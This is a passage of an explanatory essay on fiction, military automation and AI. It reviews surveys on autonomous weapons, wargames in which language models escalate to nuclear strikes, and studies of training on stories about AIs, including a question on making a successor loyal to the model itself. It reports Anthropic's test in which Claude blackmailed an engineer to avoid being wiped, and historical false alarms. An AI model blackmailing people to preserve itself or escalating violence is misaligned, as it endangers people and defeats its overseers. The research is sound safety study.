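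Reactions to a fictional machine may not apply to a real one. In a thesis experiment, Naneva presented identical robots as either real or fictional. People reported more positive attitudes when they thought the robots were real, although a less direct measure showed no such difference. A survey taken outside a cinema might therefore overstate how hostile the public would be to a system once it was on sale.

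### Asking with or without a military context

Survey questions, like stories, can describe the circumstances around a decision. In 2016 Carpenter and Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, disagreed about whether survey questions should do this. The dispute began with a legal argument by Human Rights Watch, which had cited the Martens clause against autonomous weapons. The clause, part of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty settles a question. In 2013 Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about such weapons and why, and found that a majority opposed them.

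In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a similar question and got a similar answer, with 48 per cent against autonomous weapons and 38 per cent in favour. Support rose when he told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

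Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She wrote that Horowitz had described the possible benefits as facts and had left out robots that malfunction or kill civilians. She compared this to asking about torture while assuming that it works and that a bomb is about to go off. Answers to such questions show when people will set their conscience aside, rather than what they think is right.

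Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. Most people know little about such weapons, so their answers without context may not reflect settled opinions. In real life, politicians and campaigners supply that context. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons without prompting.

Carpenter is right about the law, because conscience is a weak check if it counts only when someone has promised good results. Horowitz's method is more useful for predicting what happens when a government wants to deploy something, because the government will give its reasons. A survey that included only McKittrick's argument from *WarGames* would probably find support for his computer, but it would omit the sort of context Carpenter wanted, such as the risk of a malfunction.

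For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target. People responded to this information in similar ways in all four countries, although the Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Attitudes to these weapons therefore seem to depend on context, and on both risks and benefits, outside the United States too.

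### The people who decide

All these studies measure the opinions of the public, students or people who happened to attend an event. Very few people make deployment decisions. If two thousand Americans had a real say in whether to release or rely on a system capable of catastrophic harm, fewer than one in a hundred random samples of a thousand American adults would include any of them.

No study appears to have tested how fiction about AI affects officials, military officers or engineers. The closest evidence is Carpenter's 2013 survey. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to autonomous weapons was most concentrated among the military, the highly educated and the well informed. This contradicts the idea that people fear such weapons only because they know little about them. But it doesn't show what part, if any, fiction played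 in that opposition, and most people in the armed forces never decide which weapons to buy.

Public opinion can still affect the few people who decide, since an elected leader may avoid a system that voters hate. Horowitz pointed out that leaders also influence public opinion, because people who know little about a weapon take their cues from them. A president who wanted Colossus could probably persuade part of the public by giving a speech about human error.

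There is reason to expect specialists to react differently from the public. At the Harvard event, estimates rose except among self-described experts. An engineer may dismiss a film because of one absurd circuit board, or may notice a design fault that others miss. An officer also has to consider superiors and a budget, which are absent from a questionnaire.

A direct test would have half of a group of military officers read a story about a decision to let a system act without human approval, then give all of them a realistic proposal to do the same. The researchers would record whether each officer approved the proposal, asked for another trial or insisted on an off switch. These choices would reveal more than a question about fear. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough officers. With forty in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22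 percentage points, so a staff college would have to repeat the exercise with several years' classes.

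## Experiments on AI models: simulated wars and training on stories about dangerous AI

Military officers are hard to recruit for experiments, but researchers can put a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, through as many simulated crises as their budget allows. Some have given models command of imaginary countries with nuclear weapons, a role similar to that of the computer in *WarGames*. Others have varied how much text about dangerous AI a model learns from, to test whether such text makes it behave worse.

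### Models in command of nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models against one another in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each game, it played the leader of one of two invented powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

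Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it meant to do. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any nuclear move, even a threat, carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that turned it into a more severe one, and the other side could not tell that it was an accident.

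In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which in this game meant strikes on military targets. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident escalated to all-out war.

Eight of the thirty options were concessions, starting with symbolic gestures of restraint, but the models picked none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest option they picked was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they chose 45 times. Payne counts this as restoring the status quo, though withdrawing troops could also be seen as backing down.

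The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include one. A chance of about 9 per cent per choice would be enough to produce Payne's result. That result is therefore easier to reconcile with the less aggressive answers that Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models for advice on 76 written crises, one decision at a time and with no opponent. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an actual strike most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

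In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five older models in charge of eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days. All five escalated too, even when the simulation began without a conflict, but most rarely or never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm launched nuclear strikes in about 7 per cent of its actions.

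In *WarGames*, the computer plays until it learns that nobody can win, and then gives up control of the missiles. Payne's models could not have learned this by playing, because every game under his rules had a winner. The side that chose the more violent step gained territory, enough territory won the game, and deaths did not affect the score. Threats against cities earned their full reward only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models would have had to learn that nobody wins from what they had read about nuclear war, and they applied only part of that lesson. Claude never started an all-out war, but it threatened one in 64 per cent of its games.

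GPT-5.2 is the most worrying case for anyone considering relying on such a model. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against a rival. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. An official who had tested it only without a deadline could reasonably have called it restrained, making the same mistake as Congress in *Terminator 2*, which relied on a trial of an easier task. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not fully explain the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

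### Strategy or a familiar plot

A language model learns by continuing text, so a model in a staged crisis may be continuing the text as if it were a thriller. Payne's briefings read like the start of one. In a scenario about a surprise attack, models are told that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". In another, the country's leaders face prison or execution, and "all options must be considered". All three cases of all-out war occurred in these two scenarios.

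When Rivera and colleagues asked the version of GPT-4 without later training for its private reasoning, it once recited the opening text of *Star Wars*. Another time it addressed its plans to Morpheus, apparently the character in *The Matrix*. It followed the *Star Wars* text by starting peace negotiations, and the speech to Morpheus by wishing all nations peace and prosperity, so a model can evidently repeat a film's words without imitating its violence. Rivera and colleagues suspect a different influence, which is that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

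Payne answers a similar objection, that his models were imitating the Cold War. If they had been, he argues, they should have behaved alike and managed the crisis carefully, as the real leaders did. Instead they differed sharply and used nuclear weapons. This is a good argument that the models weren't imitating history, but a weaker one that they weren't imitating fiction. *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, both Cold War stories, end in nuclear explosions, and two models could continue the same opening in different ways, as two novelists would.

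Two experiments come close to testing the objection. Rivera and colleagues told three models that everything was a simulation with no effect on human lives, and average escalation did not change significantly. But if a model was already treating the crisis as a story, being told this gave it no reason to stop doing so. Jensen and colleagues took fixed scenarios and added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. The dramatic wording may have swayed them, but a strategist would also take a threat to the country's survival into account.

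A better test would vary the plot and the rules separately. Researchers could keep Payne's scoring but rewrite the crisis as a dispute between two grocers over shelf space, with thirty moves that have the same values as before. They could also keep the missiles and ultimatums but change the scoring so that restraint wins, and explain this to the models. A model that works out its best strategy would escalate in the grocery dispute and show restraint in the missile crisis, while a model that follows the plot would do the opposite.

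Knowing why a model recommends a nuclear strike would change the remedy more than the danger. A model that recommends a strike because the scene seems to call for it is no safer as an adviser than one that recommends it for strategic gain. Officials in a real crisis would also write about ultimatums and survival, which could prompt the same recommendation.

### How stories could make a model worse

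Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on conversations and reward good answers to make it act as a helpful assistant. Its instructions often tell it that it is an AI, and in much of the text it has learned from, AIs deceive people or turn on them. In situations the later training doesn't cover, the model may act as an AI would in such a text. Models certainly absorb these plots, since the one used to build SciFi-Benchmark could list scenes from hundreds of works from memory.

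To measure the effect, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small model from scratch (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with about 9 per cent removed, namely documents that discussed AI or described menacing non-human characters such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent extra, written by other models. The extra documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations doing the wrong thing for one version and the right thing for the other.

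Tice and colleagues then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what an AI's developers intend. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, as Agent-4 does in that scenario, and can make the successor loyal either to the developers or to the model itself. The extra documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

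| Text in training | Misaligned answers, situations in the extra documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had surprisingly little effect, adding six percentage points in the situations they described and nothing in the others. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a model at 51 per cent has lost a slight preference for the better answer but has hardly learned to scheme. Tice and colleagues also had the resources to train each version only once, so a difference of a few points might be chance.

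Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out news and research along with fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how much fictional AIs such as HAL contributed.

The differences partly survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all the versions the same training to be safe and helpful, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary version still gave misaligned answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version with good examples. The version with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has seen often. But the harm did last when the researchers added bad examples only towards the end of the first stage of training.

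### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes used blackmail in a test. In one version, a model that handles email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, gives the company's account of why Claude threatened to expose him.

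They considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour while training Claude to be helpful and harmless. Claude might have picked it up from other training, such as training to make it more capable. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, while in the test Claude was acting on its own with access to email.

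On this account, Claude treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. Kutasov and colleagues think these expectations most likely came from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model behaved much worse in a related test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The unfamiliar name seems to have made the model less likely to act as the character it had learned in safety training.

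They also tried changing the expectations by training models on documents about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, carefully made set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Fixing a problem does not necessarily show what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version of Claude without science fiction, so they have not directly tested their guess about its effect. In a separate experiment, they used no stories and instead trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, one of them for blackmail, also fell, to about 1 per cent.

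Kutasov and colleagues' case against the other two explanations is uneven. Models kept improving while Anthropic rewarded them for harmless behaviour, which counts against the idea that this training caused the blackmail. But the experiment used only rewards for harmlessness, so the rewards Anthropic uses to make models better at programming or other work might still have contributed. The researchers accept that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

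Anthropic mostly blames its own safety training, although it could have used this theory to blame novelists. That is fair, because a novelist doesn't choose what a model learns from or decide when it is ready for release.

### Adding better stories

Tice and colleagues recommend adding examples of good AI behavior to training text instead of trying to remove every bad example. In their experiment, this was more effective than removal and lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Many of the good examples show an AI considering something harmful and deciding against it. Removing all text about deception would also remove a model's chance to learn why an AI might reject it.

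The evidence that fiction in particular affects models is weaker. Tice and colleagues also rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Training on these novels had much less effect than training on documents describing how an AI should behave in a specific dangerous situation. Most of the text in a novel is about other things, and the documents also resembled the test questions. A small model may also be unable to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn to a plan for its own shutdown.

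Anthropic had more success with stories, using larger models. Adding about 12,000 stories to its other training documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories describe an AI's reasons as well as its actions, and show it setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether those qualities matter, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

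Writers have little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. The bad examples in Tice's main experiment came to about five billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly the text of 37,000 long novels, and raised misaligned answers by only six points on some questions. One more novel like *Colossus* will make no measurable difference. Writers who want to help could write more stories in which a machine could deceive people but chooses not to. Developers can also leave a book out of the training text without asking anyone to stop publishing it.

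Researchers have not yet separated the effects of fiction from those of other writing about AI. That would require training otherwise identical models with and without novels and film plots, while keeping the news and research in both. Researchers also have not combined the two kinds of experiment by having models trained on different texts play Payne's game. The models in Tice's experiment are too small to play it well, and training larger ones would be expensive. None of these experiments tests how stories affect the advice a model gives to someone like McKittrick in *WarGames*.

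## Military decisions on record, compared with the fiction

Armed forces have already faced several of the situations that novelists invented and that researchers now simulate for language models. Officers have seen false missile warnings on their screens, engineers have proposed automatic retaliation, and a supplier has refused part of what the military wanted. The US government has declassified many documents about its false alarms, and Soviet officers spoke to American interviewers after the Cold War. The account of the most recent near-disaster, however, relies on unnamed sources.

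### A test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A computer test scenario had got into the live warning display. The staff on duty could not tell this immediately and began the procedures for a real attack, while the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

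Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained what happened next in a memo that a White House aide forwarded for President Carter (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within a minute, officers at other command centres noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally, and neither they nor the launch-warning satellites had detected any. Officers held an emergency conference, one level below the one that would have included the President, and judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.

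NORAD's computers could warn of an attack but could not launch anything. NORAD had linked its warning systems through them to save time, since one system gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a missile fired from a submarine. Officers elsewhere could check a warning against sensors that they read directly. In response to the false warning, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. The error was easy to undo because no nuclear weapon had been moved.

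Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified papers on the alarms, calls this a distortion. Nobody could explain why software under test had moved into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The tape story let the public blame a careless individual, as at Three Mile Island. The State Department adviser Marshall Shulman complained internally that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that people were complacent about them, but he had no authority over the warning system.

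Brown was largely reassured. He told Carter that the design had put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". He also wrote that this accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning. But in June 1980 a different fault caused two more alerts. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages reporting 000 missiles launched, and it began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors showed no missiles. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Brown warned Carter to expect other malfunctions, and said that people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

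His confidence is reasonable if the sources of data are independent. Suppose the display shows a false attack once a year for eight minutes, and the radars do the same for unrelated reasons. The two errors would overlap with a yearly probability of about

2 × 8 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00003,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. That is once in about 33,000 years. The figure no longer holds if something real coincides with the error. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment, or a political crisis, could have made officers much readier to believe the screens.

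The 1979 false alarm closely resembles *WarGames*, and the Air Force Historical Foundation says that the incident inspired the film. In both, a simulation puts nonexistent missiles on NORAD's screens. Ordinary procedure was enough to prevent a launch in 1979, but in the film Falken has to persuade General Beringer to wait, and the computer can then try to launch by itself. In the best-known story about the alarm, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sits alone at three in the morning, a minute away from waking the President. The story comes second-hand from a colleague's memoir, and historians have since doubted that it describes this alarm.

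### The officer who distrusted the satellites

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when its computer reported an American missile launch and then four more. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov took less than five minutes to decide that the alarm was false. He told the reporter David Hoffman, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

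He also had reasons to doubt the warning. Physics Today reports that he expected a real attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The lack of radar confirmation was the best evidence, but it was not conclusive at first because radar would detect missiles some minutes later than the satellites. The expected barrage was a guess about American plans, and an attempt to kill the leaders in Moscow before they could respond might have begun with very few missiles.

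The designers of the warning system first planned a visual channel through which an operator like Petrov would help assess what the satellites detected, but later removed it to keep operators out of the process. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), they argued that leading specialists had written the algorithm and others had tested and improved it, while operators had less training and their performance depended on their emotional state. This is the unreliable-human argument, made by engineers about a real nuclear system. The computer raised the threat level automatically, and an operator could only report separately that he thought the computer was wrong.

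The designers were probably right about most nights, when a tired officer would add little to a well-tested program. But they had not anticipated that reflection of the sun. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet Air Force, writes that nobody can foresee every such event and put it into an algorithm. The minister of defence later had what one semi-official history calls a stern conversation with the chief designer.

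Petrov's superiors would probably not have started a war if he had confirmed the alarm. The alarm had already gone to the general staff automatically, and at least three more levels of command would have assessed it. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told American interviewers that the Soviets did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about fourteen minutes before the first would land. Others think the leaders would have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. On either account, a false warning of five missiles that no radar could find should not have been enough to start a war. Petrov could not be sure of that, so he deserves credit for reporting that the alarm was false.

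Petrov oversaw a computer's warnings and disputed one of them by telephone. He had no launch key, and the power to act on the warning belonged to other people. Popular retellings have him save the world alone, much like the officer in *WarGames* who refuses to turn his key. That version suits a screenplay, but an engineer needs to know that several people stood between the computer and the missiles.

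### Perimeter and the people inside it

Soviet planners did fear a small, sudden strike on their leaders, and they built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in response. If an attack destroyed the usual chain of command, special rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter is known to exist. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a Perimeter exercise on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired forty minutes apart and took them for an unremarkable test. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system was still on duty. But according to Ryabikhin, officials have disclosed nothing about how it works. The evidence on whether a machine would decide to launch comes from a few insiders, who contradict one another.

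Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed several of them for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). In December 1992 Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system to launch all remaining missiles, without anyone pushing a button. When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that it was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis.

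Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile systems for more than thirty years, gave Hines and colleagues a different history. He said his team had designed the automatic trigger, and both his director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had approved it. According to Surikov, it "was never realized" because Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, Korobushin, the same man who later told the Americans about an automatic launch system.

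Andrian Danilevich, another senior general, also said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous. Most later accounts are closer to his than to Korobushin's. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, said that a senior official would have to switch it on. It would then pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker only if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and had lost its links to the general staff. The National Security Archive therefore calls the system semi-automatic.

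Blair was uneasy that so few people would hold such power amid so much automation. The officers would be in the loop, but in a poor position to disagree with the machine, because they would have little other information and might believe that everyone they knew was dead.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an unconfirmed warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Suppose a leader would launch wrongly in 5 per cent of serious false alarms without Perimeter and in 0.5 per cent with it. Perimeter then makes the country safer as long as it itself causes a mistaken launch in fewer than 4.5 per cent of those alarms. Nobody has published evidence for any of these figures, but the argument is sound in principle and has no equivalent in *Dr. Strangelove*.

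The National Security Archive compares Perimeter to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Both are designed to ensure retaliation even if an enemy kills the people who could order it. The film's machine is always on and leaves no one a choice, whereas Perimeter, by most accounts, is inactive in peacetime and leaves the final decision to a person. Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, although Strangelove says in the film that secrecy defeats the purpose of such a machine. But a device meant to reassure a country's own leaders can work in secret, because only they need to know about it.

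Akhromeev's refusal also matters because such decisions are hard to find. He was a powerful official, and he turned down a finished design that had influential supporters. Hardly anyone in the government stories does this, and there might be no account of his refusal without one interview in 1993.

### Would the crews have fired?

In *WarGames*, McKittrick says that 22 per cent of crews failed to fire in a test. No published finding about real crews appears to match that figure, though the results of any such American or Soviet test may still be secret.

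In the nearest documented case, Harold Hering, an American major training for missile duty, asked in 1973 how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. He had not refused to launch, but the Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. This suggests that the service tried to remove doubters before they reached a silo, so its crews may have been more obedient than the ones in the film. The Soviet engineers who cut the operator's visual channel resemble McKittrick more closely than any American official does. But they distrusted operators' skill and nerves, and Ryabikhin does not report how often operators had failed.

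### A false report in the right format

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

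According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

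This account comes entirely from unnamed sources, four of them according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not answer CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN, so they don't corroborate it. The claim that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but nobody can tell how Beijing would have responded.

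If the account is accurate, the chatbot controlled no weapons. People asked the question, circulated the answer, planned the operation and stopped it. They had kept formal control, but they trusted a document. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the error happened under direct human supervision, while the public was worrying about machines that escape it.

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. Suppose officers know that a chatbot's answers are right 60 per cent of the time and that standard intelligence reports are right 95 per cent of the time. Reformatting a chatbot's answer as a standard report would raise their confidence in it from 60 to 95 per cent without adding any evidence. In 1979 officers could check a false display against radars and satellites, but a reader of the 2026 report had one finished text that already mixed public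 and secret sources. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), from a blog on Russian nuclear forces, notes that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches a conclusion, and so cannot be certain that it is right.

| Warning | What was false | What exposed the error | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A test scenario on a live display | Radars and satellites showed nothing | Fighters and the President's command aircraft took off |
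| June 1980 | Digits in a routine message | The sensors showed nothing | Bomber crews started their engines |
| September 1983 | A satellite's reading of sunlight | An officer's doubts, and no sign on radar | The alarm had reached the general staff |
| Spring 2026 | A chatbot's reading of a cargo | Officials looked into the report's origin | Aircraft took off and a boarding party prepared |

The warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were subject to a procedure designed to test them. In 2026, according to CNN, the check came late and may have depended on somebody's curiosity. American officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying their output. This also makes it hard to decide who should answer for the report, because people other than the analyst, who is the obvious person to blame, chose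 the tools, omitted the rules and approved the operation.

*Fail-Safe* is the closest to this case, because its bomber crew also acts on a message that looks valid but is wrong. However, Colonel Grady ignores everyone who tries to call him back, as he was trained to, whereas the officials in 2026 could still cancel the boarding. No famous story about dangerous AI has a plot that depends on how a report was formatted.

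### The January strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" in January. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* quotes his promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" so that America would lead in military AI. Under the accompanying memo, three million civilian and military personnel would get direct access to the best American models, at every level of classification. The stated reasons are that America has to stay ahead of China and that its forces have to decide faster.

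Both reasons have some force. An army that takes an hour to find a target may lose to one that takes a minute. But more users will produce more errors. If three million people each ask an AI system one important question a week, and one answer in a hundred thousand is wrong and convincing enough to get past every check, the military will act on thirty false answers a week. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and intelligence veterans said the tools also increase the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

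The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes race pressure in terms close to those used in the fictional war rooms. When more than 1,300 AI workers asked the country to slow development, people inside the Trump administration and elsewhere answered, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at about six months. This is a better reason than the Soviet leaders have in *Dr. Strangelove*, since China really is developing the technology. But it is a reason to continue research, not to check intelligence reports less carefully, since reading a ship's manifest twice would not shorten the lead.

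### A supplier refuses two uses

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, which the company was already supplying. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to drop these exceptions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

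The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. A commander also cannot base plans on a tool that its maker might forbid him to use in the middle of a war. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using the models for either purpose. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, but it did not rule out autonomous weapons forever. On surveillance, it argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing law had not anticipated.

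If the Pentagon had no such plans, the exceptions would have restricted it little at first, but it would have needed a supplier's permission to change its mind. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should judge when a model is reliable enough for a weapon. The maker probably knows more about how its model fails, but it is unelected and has its own reputation and income to protect. The government has the legitimacy to decide, but it is under pressure to keep up with rivals. An independent test with a published standard would answer both objections, but neither side's position included one.

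The ban showed how quickly a military can come to depend on a system. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of the President's announcement. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one. Later accounts of the ban differ. In mid-August the Inquirer described it as still in force, while Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, written after CNN's report in September, says the government "briefly banned" the company.

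Other companies took the business. Engadget lists a reported February agreement for the military to use SpaceXAI's Grok, and deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. A Pentagon official told the Inquirer that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official meant this as proof of agility, but four days is very little time for the department to test a model on its own problems. Google had presumably tested it before release.

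The story closest to Anthropic's refusal is Sheckley's "Watchbird", in which the manufacturer Gelsen twice objects vaguely and gives way. Anthropic named the uses it objected to, accepted the penalty and went to court, which nobody in the story does before the machines cause harm. In both cases, other companies were ready to supply the customer. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of two uses, at least on paper, and made the public aware of the question, but it did not settle whether the Pentagon would one day build such weapons with another company's model.

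### What governments have promised

The firmest promises concern nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the American government to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over that decision. The statement was a summary of a meeting and included no inspections or penalties, but others can quote it to either government.

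The language is looser for other weapons. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a fully autonomous weapon could comply.

After Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in late 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had reached a broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account included a more general line about keeping AI under human control.

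Even if it had been written down, Bessent's version would not have prevented the operation against the Chinese ship, because humans were involved in that decision throughout. A rule requiring someone to compare an AI-assisted report with the original intelligence before aircraft take off might have prevented it. According to the officials who spoke to CNN, the American military had no common rule of this kind.

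## AI companies' release decisions on record, compared with the fiction

Court cases, company documents and news reports now reveal a fair amount about AI companies' decisions to release chatbots to customers. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had voted for the dismissal but then signed a letter asking for Altman's return.

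A popular explanation was that Sutskever had seen something terrifying in the laboratory. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who had helped recruit Sutskever, wanted to know what had scared him so much. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery they thought might threaten humanity.

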